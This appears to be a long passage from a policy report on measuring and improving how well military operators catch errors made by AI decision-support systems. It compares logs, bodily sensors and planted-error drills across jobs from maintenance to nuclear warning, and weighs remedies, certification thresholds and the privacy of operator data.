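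1. Can the decision wait?
2. Can the force undo it?
3. Can testers hold back a false output before other people act on it?
4. Does the operator have attention to spare?
5. Can she wear sensors, or sit in front of them?
6. Will anyone find out whether the output was right?
7. Would an enemy gain from the data?

Whether a decision can wait, be undone or be held back matters mostly when testers plant errors in live work. Hunter and colleagues warn testers about fast and irreversible decisions, and also about open-ended decisions and work with few fail-safes. An operator who can only press "accept" or "reject" can do little with a planted error, and software can block both buttons, but an analyst who can also phone a colleague or ask for a new satellite image can spread the error in ways that the software doesn't control.

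An operator needs spare attention for any method that asks her to do something extra, such as answering questions or rating her trust, but not for logs or eye trackers.

Sensors have to suit the operator's working conditions as well as the operator. In *Quantifying and Predicting Human Performance for Effective Human-Autonomy Teaming*, Ma-Wyatt, Fidock and Abbass list five requirements for measuring people who control robotic ground vehicles. The measure must not interfere with the task, which rules out freezing a realistic exercise to ask questions. It must also run continuously, be sensitive enough to detect relevant changes, detect them quickly, and work in any posture. They consider heart rate, sweating and skin temperature too slow in most cases. They think eye tracking and recordings of the brain's electrical activity meet all five requirements, although getting consistent results in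 natural settings is still difficult. Consistency is much less of a problem when the operator sits at the same desk every day.

Whether the truth comes out matters mostly for logs, since testers already know the answer to a planted error.

Every method of monitoring operators produces results that an enemy could use, which is a reason to keep them secret. An enemy who knew that a crew missed most after 3 a.m. could attack then, and one who had a list of the decoys that fooled analysts would know which decoys to build. Ukraine's defence AI chief told Reuters that the system with more data, and a better understanding of it, will gain the advantage (Hunder, 2026, *Ukraine’s defense AI chief predicts ‘new paradigm’ of warfare*). He was talking about competing AI systems, but his remark also suggests why an enemy would want to steal a file of operators' weaknesses. A force can usually protect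 such a file as it protects other secrets. A sensor that transmits by radio near the front is harder to protect, because its signal can reveal the operator's location.

### The applications compared

In the table below, a dagger marks a method that somebody has tried on similar work, though often with students or volunteers, in a simulator or in a civilian company. The other entries are based only on reasoning, and a trial could show that they are wrong.

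| Application | Logs | Bodily sensors | Live planted errors | What to keep in a simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance and logistics | Yes: orders and repairs already go through software | Rarely worth it: mechanics move around, and others can recheck their work | Yes, if the system can hold the order or repair | Faults that could bring down an aircraft |
| Imagery analysis away from combat | Yes: software can record which images she opened | Yes: she sits at a screen | Yes: the report can wait | Urgent requests in a crisis |
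| Deliberate target development | Yes: each stage leaves a file | Yes: she sits at a desk | Only in files that can't reach the target list | Final approval of a strike† |
| Cyber defence | Yes†: alerts and responses are digital | At an office desk, but probably not on a submarine | Yes†, with attacks that do no damage | Attacks that could disable a ship or weapon |
| Drones and robotic vehicles | Yes†: commands go through software | At a fixed station; harder in a moving vehicle | Only on unarmed missions that aren't urgent | Armed missions† |
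| Air defence | Yes, though an aircraft's identity may stay in doubt | Yes: consoles are fixed | No: a false track could cause a launch in seconds | All planted errors |
| Cockpit | Yes: aircraft systems can record commands | Possibly†: the seat is fixed, but flying disturbs the readings | No: the pilot may react before testers can withdraw the error | All planted errors† |
| Infantry under fire | Partly: soldiers make many decisions away from any software | No: running and fear affect the same signals | No: soldiers have no attention to spare | All planted errors |
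| Nuclear warning and command | Yes, under strict secrecy | Possibly: consoles are fixed, but the data would be very sensitive | Never: a false warning could start a war | All planted errors |

### Slow work

Suppose software recommends replacing a helicopter's fuel pump, and testers change the part number to one that doesn't fit. If the mechanic orders the part, the ordering system can stop the request and tell her about the test. The force will usually learn about real mistakes of this kind too, because the wrong pump won't fit. Testing becomes more dangerous near the end of a repair. A mechanic who wrongly clears a helicopter to fly may have only minutes to correct herself, so testers should remove any planted error well before that point.

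An analyst who counts aircraft at a foreign airfield for a weekly report has even more time. Testers could delete one of the software's labels, see whether she notices the unlabelled aircraft, and hold her report for a day. They would have to make sure she didn't pass her count to a colleague writing a different report. They should also stop planting errors if a crisis begins, because commanders could then base a decision on a routine count that same night.

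Deliberate target development is the hardest of the slow jobs to classify because its result can kill people. It means preparing strikes days or weeks ahead, usually against fixed sites such as buildings.

In their military example, which concerns threat warnings, Hunter and colleagues would run drills only in a training environment. If the same rule covered all military work, it would also exclude live drills in target development.

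However, their general argument doesn't require this. They let testers run a live drill on doctors' emails because the email system can block a message and most messages aren't urgent. A target file that nobody will act on for a week can also be blocked and isn't urgent. Their military example lacks these advantages because its operators respond to threats as they happen.

The best reason for extending the ban is that a mistake in a target file could do far more harm than a mistake in most emails. Suppose a unit checks 20,000 recommendations a year and testers plant errors in 200 of them. If the block fails for one planted error in 10,000, there is about a 2% chance each year that at least one escapes. If the AI also makes its own mistakes in 5% of recommendations and the analysts catch 90% of them, about 100 real errors get past the analysts every year. Each percentage point added to the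 catch rate would stop another 10.

On these invented figures, the drills would only have to improve checking slightly to justify the risk. But there is no good evidence yet that they improve it at all, and many failures could happen at once if a faulty software update disabled the block and released every planted error in the queue. Some people would also see a moral difference between failing to stop a machine's mistake and deliberately planting one in a file that could lead to a strike on someone's house.

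A training-only rule therefore seems too strict for the early stages of target development but right for the later ones. Testers could give an analyst altered old files, but only in a workspace with no connection to the target list. The workspace would also have to block her messages to other units and her requests for new images. No planted material should remain in a target's file by the time a commander can order a strike on it.

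### Cyber defence

Defending computer networks probably tolerates live testing better than any other work in the table, because organisations already attack their own networks to find weaknesses. *ADR* (2026) describes a system that monitors the AI agents a company uses and sends suspicious sessions to human analysts. The analysts judged 34% of these alerts to be real threats and 49% false alarms. The other 17% were accurate but harmless, and came mainly from the company's own security teams and from penetration tests, in which specialists try to break in with permission.

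About a third of the alerts that had found something real were harmless (17 of 51). Analysts who notice this may start to dismiss real attacks as exercises, so a military unit that often tests its network should require the same response to every attack.

These tests look for weaknesses in the network and don't necessarily score the analysts. *SAIBERSOC* (Rosso, Campobasso and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to score them by automatically inserting artificial attacks into a working security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's network. The method records how many attacks the team detects and how long it takes to investigate them. The researchers tested it with 124 students, so it isn't clear how well it would work in a military unit.

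Staged attacks also provide ground truth. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (2026) describes a small network that researchers built from one server and two workstations and filled with ordinary activity such as web browsing. They then imitated the methods of APT29, a state-sponsored hacking group, and labelled every resulting alert as true or false by hand. They could label the alerts because they knew exactly what the attacker had done, which defenders in a real attack often don't know.

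To test an analyst's reliance on AI, testers would need to stage an attack, make the software label it as harmless, and see whether she overrules the label. If the software correctly flags the attack, she only has to agree, so her reliance isn't tested. The test is safe if the staged attack can do no damage.

Testers should also count how many planted attacks the analysts never opened. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, cite a 2023 report by the security company Vectra AI, which found that teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and couldn't deal with 67% of them. If testers placed 100 planted alerts at random in such a queue, about 67 would go unopened. Even with perfect judgement, the team could catch at most about 33, and training the analysts to recognise attacks would hardly help.

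Conklin and colleagues' proposal is for submarines, where cyber defence is much harder to monitor. In their concept, the sailor who operates the combat system also watches a security display for a network of nearly a thousand devices. Many of the alerts concern faults the crew can't fix at sea. Conklin and colleagues consider sensors on the body invasive, fragile or unacceptable for this job, although these sensors have estimated workload with better than 90% accuracy in the laboratory.

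Instead, they would estimate the crew's workload from data that the submarine already records. A torpedo in the water, more than 15 tracked contacts or three manoeuvres in an hour would count as high workload. Running deep would normally count as low workload. The software would hold back minor alerts when workload was high, but it would interrupt more readily whenever the submarine's outside connections made an attack more likely.

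This is a sensible way to avoid overwhelming the crew, but it estimates how busy the control room is, not whether the sailor is paying attention. A long, quiet watch in deep water would count as low workload, yet people start missing rare signals on such watches. Conklin and colleagues also say their main claim, that these data predict how well people review alerts, is an untested hypothesis.

Their design has two features that would be useful elsewhere. The software keeps every alert that it handled alone, and it periodically forces the operator to review a sample of them. If another person established the right answers, those reviews could reveal which alerts the software was wrongly hiding. The software also ignores some signals that an enemy might influence, such as how fast the display changes. Otherwise the enemy could make the crew look overloaded and get the software to hide the alerts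 about an attack.

### Drones and robotic vehicles

Huang, Cooke and colleagues (2020), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, looked for ways to measure teamwork in a US Army concept where seven soldiers in one crewed vehicle also control two robotic vehicles. They rated each measure from 0 to 3 for how readily available its data would be. Records of who spoke to whom got a 3. Data on when operators took manual control got a 2, while eye tracking and freezing a simulation to ask questions each got a 1.

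These were the project team's first estimates, and the measures still needed testing. But the order makes sense, because a crew already uses the radio and controls, whereas an eye tracker is extra equipment that has to work in a moving vehicle. In the long term, the team aimed to find measures that don't interrupt the crew and that software can analyse in real time.

In a simulator experiment that Ma-Wyatt and colleagues describe, people looked for bags of UN food aid while either supervising a robotic vehicle or driving it remotely. They found significantly more bags when supervising. They also found more of the bags along the vehicle's path than of those further away, which suggests that a test with targets only on the road would overstate how much operators notice.

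People did better around the moment they switched between supervising and driving than at other times. A force that expected operators to be most confused then, and so concentrated its testing there, would have measured their best performance in this experiment.

On a real surveillance flight, testers could put a known object on the ground, such as one of the army's own trucks, and see whether the crew reports it. Nothing on the screen would be false, so testers would have no planted output to withdraw. The drone should be unarmed and not share the sighting with armed units, because someone might attack the truck.

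### High volume and short decisions in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine makes most of these methods much harder to use. Digi24's *Delta, cea mai puternică armă a Ucrainei*, a Romanian account of a New York Times report, describes how a Ukrainian officer entered a Russian soldier's position into Delta, the army's battlefield software. It appeared on a map visible to every nearby unit, and three attack drones were in the air within minutes. If a tester had planted that sighting, he would have had only those minutes to withdraw it from everyone's screen, or the drones might have found Ukrainian soldiers or civilians there.

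Logging still works under these conditions. When another officer selected a Russian howitzer on the map, Delta listed when it was first seen, how many times it had been attacked and which units had attacked it. Drones also record video, so a force may learn the truth about a target within minutes of the attack. If these records also included who approved each attack and what that person had seen, a force could use them to study operators.

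The volume of targets is harder to judge. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief says that Ukraine's Avengers software can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, or about one every 50 seconds, day and night. People still validate targets, but the article asks when this validation becomes a fiction because exhausted analysts approve recommendations they can't properly assess.

How carefully analysts can check the 12,000 weekly cases depends on how many analysts there are. At two minutes per case, the work would take 400 hours a week, or 40 hours each for ten people. A hundred people could check much more carefully, while two would have to approve nearly everything unread. A second reviewer, working far from the front, could recheck a random 240 cases in about eight hours. At this volume, sampling the records is realistic, but interrupting analysts to ask them questions is mostly impractical.

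Heavy losses make it difficult to score individuals. One brigade reported losing up to 70% of its drone operators in a week, according to The Cipher Brief. If a unit loses 14 of its 20 operators, last month's pooled catch rate mostly reflects people who are no longer there. Frontline units also have only 50% to 60% of the soldiers they should have, so few can spare someone to supervise a drill. It would be more useful to look for displays and procedures that cause mistakes in many units, because those remain when the operators change.

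Sometimes the operator can't check the machine at all. In *«Знайшов – уразив»*, a report in Ukrainian, Martyshchenko quotes a user who says the AI can detect a target from a kilometre away when the person may not see it. An operator who can't see the target can't tell whether the software has mislabelled a tractor as a tank, so testing whether she rejects the wrong label would measure her guessing. A tester could still score her earlier decision to send the drone to an area where there might be tractors.

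Ukraine's Octopus interceptor goes further and destroys incoming drones without a person approving each interception. The Cipher Brief argues that requiring approval during a mass attack could lead to more deaths than it prevented. It proposes reserving human approval for slow, high-stakes decisions and having the military write a short statement for each type of mission that says where people are involved and why. Such a statement would also help testers by identifying a decision that a person makes and that testers can score.

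### Air defence, cockpits and infantry

An air-defence crew sits at fixed consoles, so the force could record where the crew looks throughout a watch. Planting a false track to test the crew would be reckless, though, even if the software could stop the crew's own missile from launching. Neighbouring batteries may share the same picture of the sky, and one of them might fire. During a real attack, the crew could also waste time on the false track while a missile approached.

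A fighter pilot is strapped into a seat and already wears a helmet and other equipment that could hold sensors. But tight turns and fear also affect the body, which makes the readings hard to interpret. Planted errors are more dangerous, because a false missile warning might make a pilot turn sharply into another aircraft even if the software removed the warning a second later.

Infantry under fire are the hardest operators to monitor. They run and lie down, which spoils most bodily measurements, and they may decide whether to shoot without touching a computer. It may be impossible to establish afterwards what a soldier could see from behind a wall. Logs from a handheld device might show what information the AI gave him and when, but they would be only a partial record. A simulator can't reproduce the fear of being under fire, but it can test whether a soldier notices that the AI has mislabelled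 something.

### Nuclear warning and command

Hunter and colleagues say that nuclear command must never hold live drills, because it is extremely dangerous for an AI system to mislead its user there even once. An accident in 1979 supports their view.

On 9 November that year, computers at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that warns of attacks on North America, falsely showed a mass missile raid to people who thought it could be real. GAO's *NORAD’s Missile Warning System* (1981) says that test data had accidentally entered the live system. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* attributes the alarm to a technician who loaded a training tape. The National Security Archive, a group that publishes declassified documents, calls this a distortion and says that the data came from attack-simulation software being tested at the time.

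The system spread the false information through the nuclear command network. American missile crews went to their highest alert, bomber crews boarded their planes, and the president's airborne command post took off without him, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. Radar sites reported no attack, and satellites hadn't confirmed one after six minutes, so leaders decided not to retaliate.

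Nobody had intended to test the crews, but an error planted for a test could have had the same effect if it had escaped. The people in this case rejected the false warning when tensions between the two countries were relatively low, and nobody planning a drill should rely on that.

The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* adds that the Soviet leadership complained to Washington about the "extreme danger" of false warnings. This is a further reason to ban live drills, because another government would see only bomber crews preparing to take off, even if testers had marked the planted error so that their own software recognised it.

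NORAD later built a separate facility for developing and testing software away from the live system. It needed one because a component that had caused a false alert on 3 June 1980 caused another during testing on 6 June. GAO (1985) attributed the false warnings to a faulty chip and lax test procedures.

If a country's safety depends on these operators, it ought to know how good they are. After the false alarms, Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that such warnings were virtually inevitable, but that "human safeguards" would keep them from getting out of control.

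Real incidents provide too little evidence to estimate how often operators catch false alarms. GAO lists five occasions between October 1979 and June 1980 when a possible threat led to a conference of senior officers. One followed a real Soviet training launch, and the other four were false alarms. Nobody retaliated after any of the four, but people who caught only 47% of false alarms would still have about a 5% chance of catching four in a row. Getting more evidence would require more false alarms, which nobody should want.

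Testers could learn more by using a simulator in a separate facility. They could replay the false data from 1979 to officers, with and without the radar reports that contradicted it, and measure how long each officer took to doubt the warning. Logs from the live system would show how quickly officers normally check such reports.

### Why the most dangerous jobs are the hardest to test

Live testing is often least tolerable where an operator's error would do the most harm, because fast, irreversible decisions leave no time to correct a mistake by the operator or the tester. Deliberate target development is a partial exception, since a mistake can be lethal but there is usually time to stop it.

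For air defence and nuclear command, the evidence about planted errors therefore has to come from simulators, where operators may check more carefully than usual. A force could estimate the size of this effect by testing the same people in a simulator and during real work, in a job where errors can be planted in both. Suppose imagery analysts miss 10% of planted errors in a simulator and 25% of similar ones during real work. An air-defence commander whose crews miss 10% in a simulator would then have good reason not to plan on the same rate on duty, although the two jobs are too different to conclude that the crews would miss 25%.

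## Acting on the results

When operators miss too many errors, the scores can help their commander choose a suitable remedy. He will probably want to send them on a course, which may help if they lack a skill but not if they are exhausted or if the display hides the date of a satellite image.

### Matching the remedy to the failure

| What the results show | What to try first |
|---|---|
| Most of the crew misses the same errors | Change the software, display, procedure or staffing |
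| An operator can't tell wrong outputs from correct ones (low d′) | Put better evidence on screen, allow more time, or train her |
| She can tell them apart but rejects too few or too many (wrong c) | Tell her how often the machine errs and how bad each kind of mistake is |
| She does well early in a watch and badly later | Shorten the watch, rotate operators, or shift tasks between her and the machine |

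A force should look for crew-wide failures first, because otherwise it may retrain twenty people to cope with one bad screen.

A wrong threshold is probably the easiest problem to fix. If a missed error is *k* times as bad as a false rejection, an operator should reject any output with more than a 1 in (*k* + 1) chance of being wrong. Operator B in the scoring example didn't reject outputs until that chance reached about 30%. If his commander thinks a missed error is 20 times as bad, B should reject at about 5%. He can't calculate the chance for every target, but his supervisor could show him a batch of outputs that he found slightly odd but accepted, and tell him how many were wrong.

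Giving operators more time is less certain to help. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, notes that the effect of time pressure on automation bias may depend on the task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that the strength of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. Most of the evidence on remedies comes from doctors and online volunteers, so a force should test a remedy on some of its own operators before relying on it.

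### Training and experience

AI can still mislead doctors who have studied its limits. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT. One group received error-free suggestions, while the other received suggestions with deliberate, serious mistakes and scored significantly lower. Every doctor had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether they would have done worse without it.

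Training people to notice their own reasoning errors has had mixed results in medicine. According to *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine*, mental health professionals who had such training made fewer diagnostic errors in a randomised trial, but similar training didn't reduce medical students' errors in another study.

Long experience of the task helps more clearly, though not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with advice they believed came from a new AI product. The advice was right for the first 10, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the other 40. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the advice was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82% to 46%. A reliable military system would build trust in the same way, by working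 well for its first few months.

Other studies of experts are more reassuring. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. All four tested experts on tasks like their own work, while five of the nine used paid online workers, who had no stake in the task and little reason to check the AI's advice. Those five studies may therefore exaggerate how easily AI misleads professionals. This fits the West Point result, in which cadets followed wrong advice less often than civilians.

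Kahn and colleagues recommend qualification standards for users' understanding of a system. They also cite a study in which drivers who first used more capable automation carried some of their trust in it over to other systems. An analyst who moves from an accurate targeting system to a worse one may do the same, so she should requalify on the new system, ideally by practising on mistakes it has made.

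### Prompts that make people think first

A cognitive forcing function interrupts a person before she can simply accept the machine's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three in an experiment with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI gave advice, and in a quarter of cases it picked the wrong ingredient. Some participants saw the advice and a short explanation immediately. Others had to click to see the advice, answer the question themselves first, or wait 30 seconds.

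| | Advice shown at once | Forcing prompt | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | – |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Picked the right ingredient overall | 56% | 57% | 42% |

The prompts more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, although people still did much better on those cases without AI. The prompts made no significant difference overall. Based on the averages, people with prompts seem to have done slightly worse when the AI was right (about 67% instead of 72%), though chance could explain a gap this small.

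If the gap is real, it matters more for accurate systems. Suppose the same changes applied to 1,000 outputs, of which 50 were wrong. Operators would catch about 10 more errors but wrongly reject about 48 more correct outputs. The prompts would be worthwhile only if a missed error were at least about five times as bad as a false rejection. That is likely for a strike, but doubtful for a routine supply order.

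People who enjoy demanding thinking also gained more from the prompts. When the AI was wrong, their share of fully correct answers rose from 2% to 11%, while other people's rose from 3% to 6%. The smaller rise could be due to chance. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which three kinds of forcing prompt did not reduce bias among 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

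Prompts also take time and try operators' patience. A 30-second wait on each of 200 outputs takes 100 minutes out of a shift. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can increase mental load and reduce performance. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between their three designs. A force could therefore start with the button, which takes a second, and save anything slower for outputs that could lead to someone's death.

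An operator satisfaction survey would be a poor way to choose between displays. In the meal experiment, the more people liked a design, the worse they tended to do with it when the AI was wrong.

### Explanations and warning lights

Explanations seem to help when they make checking easy. According to *AI Watchdog*, five studies with 731 participants found that explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. For example, a paragraph on why a building is probably a barracks may take as long to check as the original photographs, while a link to the one photograph that shows the sentry post takes a few seconds.

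The format of a model's answer also affects how well people judge it. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* summarises a 2026 study in which radiologists diagnosed most accurately when a language model showed its reasoning step by step. They were more likely to follow wrong suggestions when it listed several possible diagnoses, even though doctors commonly use such lists. Analysts might similarly ask for a ranked list because they are used to one, and then check it less well.

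Warnings about particular outputs look promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial with 72 physicians trained in AI. They assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT, and the advice on three of the cases contained deliberate errors. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light for each case based on ratings by three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9. The trial tested both cues together, so it can't show whether the traffic light alone would have worked.

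A traffic-light indicator for military use would need its own test. Three models that all used the same outdated database could produce a green light for a strike on a school, and an operator who trusted the light might check less than she would without it.

### Shorter watches and automation that steps in

*Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that people are least likely to catch a machine's errors when it is usually reliable, they have several tasks at once and their shift is ending. A force can change its operators' workloads and shifts, though it wouldn't want a less reliable machine.

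Rotation requires more staff. Covering one console around the clock in eight-hour shifts takes three people a day. If each spends only half the shift at the screen, it takes six, though rotation adds fewer staff overall if they have other useful work for the remaining hours. Each handover also brings in someone who doesn't yet know what is happening. On a console with two seats, the operators could hand over at different times so that one of them always knows the situation.

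Adaptive automation moves tasks between the operator and the machine depending on the operator's condition. Rauffet designed assistance triggered by a live estimate of mental workload, and describes such a system as either a teammate that shares the work or a coach that watches over the team.

Overloaded and bored operators need opposite kinds of help. The machine should take work from someone handling six drones in an attack, and probably give work back to someone watching an empty sky. A system that takes over whenever performance drops would leave the bored operator with even less to do. It would also need an accurate detector. The one in the earlier example gives about 46 false alarms in an eight-hour watch, and an operator whose tasks changed hands that often might lose track of what she was responsible for. For now, a fixed timetable of breaks looks safer.

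### When most of the crew fails

When most of a crew accepts the same wrong output, the cause may be model drift, in which the software's training data no longer match the world because the world has changed. A program that learned to recognise vehicles in one region may do badly in another. In 2022, the National Academies found that the Pentagon had no system for periodically checking its AI for drift or for telling operators how well a model suited their problem.

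The National Academies proposed a repository where users and supervisors could record a system's strange behaviour for routine analysis. They also wanted a way to track software changes and cases where operators misused the AI or stopped using it. These records would be most helpful together. If catch rates fell in the same month that the supplier changed the display, the unit should investigate that change before retraining the crew.

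The operators' surroundings may also contribute to poor results. The National Academies describe an AI system for detecting eye disease that matched specialists in controlled tests but was unusable in clinics in Thailand, because of problems that researchers found only when they went there. A commander could likewise learn a lot by sitting beside the operators for a night.

Sometimes a crew performs poorly because nobody in the room feels free to disagree. Yee-Kuang Heng, writing about AI in decisions to go to war, recommends training people to challenge assumptions and groupthink, and building institutions that support those who do. His article gives no data on how well this works. Researchers could easily try it in a simulator by asking one member in each of half the crews to argue against all of the AI's recommendations.

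### Deciding that a crew may not use a system

Some crews will remain unsafe with a particular system even after retraining. The force can derive the minimum catch rate from the number of uncaught errors it is willing to accept:

minimum catch rate = 1 − (uncaught errors the force will accept ÷ errors the machine makes)

If the force will accept 5 uncaught errors per 1,000 outputs and the machine makes 50, the crew must catch 90% of them. If the machine makes 100, the crew must catch 95%. The force also needs a limit on false rejections, or a crew could pass by rejecting every output.

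The test result should be good enough that luck can't easily explain it. Suppose a crew of 20 operators faces 20 errors each, or 400 in total. If they catch 372 (93%), the crew can pass, because a crew with a true catch rate of only 90% would do that well less than 3% of the time. If they catch 365 (91%), the crew needs more testing, because a 90% crew would do that well more than 20% of the time. People may check more carefully in a simulator than on duty, so the force should add a margin.

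The senior commander who will answer for the mistakes is the best person to set the limit, and should do so before the test, with advice from lawyers and engineers. The people who run the test shouldn't set it, and neither should the people who want to use the system. Testers from outside the unit should then measure the crew. The unit's own commander should be able to stop using the system at any time, but only the senior commander should be able to overrule a failed result, in writing and with an expiry date.

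Letting a crew use a system after failing its test may occasionally be justified. If missiles are approaching a ship and its only air-defence crew failed last week, forbidding them to use the system could kill everyone aboard. A failure can also lead to a partial ban. Analysts who do badly with moving vehicles might still use the software for fixed sites, and a crew that does badly at 60 cases an hour might pass at 20.

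Air forces already ground pilots who fail a check flight. Similarly, after its 2023 recall, Tesla added a feature that suspends drivers from its steering software if they repeatedly fail to pay attention. But Kahn and colleagues report that users could ignore safety features in the same update, and suspending a military crew would not work if the crew could simply dismiss the suspension.

According to the National Academies, an existing standard rates human readiness from 1 to 9, but it measures how far a system's designers have taken account of its users. A system could score 9 and still be dangerous with a newly arrived crew. A crew's approval to operate the system should therefore name the software version and lapse when the software or much of the crew changes.

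### Gaming the scores

Once scores matter, people will look for easy ways to improve them. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* describes cars that check whether drivers are attentive by measuring force on the steering wheel. Inattentive drivers can pass this check by placing objects on the wheel.

An operator can look alert by rejecting outputs at random, but a force that counts false rejections as well as caught errors will notice. If B randomly rejects one in ten of the outputs he would otherwise have accepted, he catches 2 more errors, and his catch rate rises from 60% to 64%. But he also rejects about 93 more correct outputs, and his d′ falls from about 2.3 to 1.5.

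Commanders can game the scores too, perhaps without realising it. Suppose a crew's ability hasn't changed, and its commander compares this year with last year on ten unrelated measures. If each has a 5% chance of showing a significant improvement by luck, there is a 40% chance that at least one will (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and he could report that one in good faith. Registering the main measures with someone outside the unit before the year begins, and publishing the results for all of them afterwards, would make this much harder.

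### Careers, discipline and the example of aviation

If 20 operators all catch 80% of errors in the long run and each is tested on 20 planted errors, the lowest scorer will typically catch 12 or 13 and the highest 19. A promotion board comparing 60% or 65% with 95% might end someone's career over a difference due to chance.

The same noise can make a useless course look effective. If the commander retrains only the lowest scorer, her next score will probably be nearer 80% whether or not she learned anything. To find out whether the course works, he should choose at random who takes it.

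Airlines handle such data better. They routinely analyse recordings from ordinary flights to find problems such as approaches that are too fast. In the United States, where these programmes are voluntary, the aviation regulator has promised not to use data from approved programmes to punish airlines or their staff, except for criminal or deliberate acts. Analysts normally don't see the crew's names. If they need to know what happened, a gatekeeper, often from the pilots' union, contacts the crew confidentially.

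This arrangement gives pilots a reason to be honest, and the airline learns more from what they say than from the recording alone. A force could use drill scores the same way, for coaching and finding common causes, but not for promotion or punishment.

Many armed forces have no union to supply a gatekeeper, so someone outside the operator's chain of command, such as a safety officer, would have to do the job. Confidentiality must not protect people responsible for an unlawful strike, so the force should keep drill scores separate from the records of real decisions, which investigators must be able to obtain. Anyone who falsifies those records or knowingly approves an unlawful strike should face discipline, whatever their catch rate.

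If an operator keeps scoring badly over hundreds of cases, moving her to other work protects the people her mistakes could kill. The force can do this without recording it as misconduct.

### Data from the body

Heart rates and brain signals raise harder questions than catch rates, because they can reveal illness, pregnancy or heavy drinking as well as inattention.

A soldier's consent to being monitored by a sensor means little if she expects to lose a posting for refusing. Pentagon research rules forbid superiors to influence whether service members take part, which is sensible for any trial of sensors. For daily use, it would be more honest for the force to say that the sensor is mandatory and justify the order. It would have to show that the sensor improves safety and that a less intrusive record, such as a log of the files a soldier opened, couldn't do the same job. Few of the sensors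 described so far would meet both conditions.

Medical confidentiality may protect soldiers less than they expect. American health-privacy rules let doctors disclose service members' records to commanders for purposes such as judging fitness for duty. Readings from a wristband issued by the unit may not count as medical records, so the force should write its own rules for those readings before it distributes the wristbands.

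It should also delete most of the data quickly. A live detector needs only a baseline for each operator and the last few minutes of readings. Developers who want longer records to improve the detector can ask for volunteers. Removing names doesn't help much in a small unit, because anyone with the duty roster can work out which of four people was at the console at 3 a.m.

In January 2018, researchers noticed that a public map of exercise routes from the fitness app Strava showed the outlines of military bases in places such as Syria and Afghanistan, even though it contained no names. An enemy who captured a crew's readings could learn who was ill or close to exhaustion, and perhaps whom to pressure. The safest design processes the signals on the device, sends only an alert and stores nothing an enemy could read.

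The case for letting commanders see the data is that they are responsible for everyone's lives. A commander who puts an exhausted operator in charge of air defence could get hundreds of people killed, and tired people are often bad at judging how tired they are. Commanders can already learn that a doctor has grounded a pilot, and it seems odd to tell them less about someone who controls missiles.

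The case against is that operators who fear for their careers will hide problems. They may loosen the sensor strap, drink more coffee before a watch or avoid the doctor. Commanders may also read too much into the numbers, since most of a detector's alarms could be false.

Commanders get most of the benefit from knowing that an operator needs a rest, and they don't need to see her pulse for that. A medical officer could keep the readings and tell the commander only that the operator should come off watch. If no medical officer is available, the device could prompt the operator and the colleague beside her to swap seats, and keep no record of who asked for the break.
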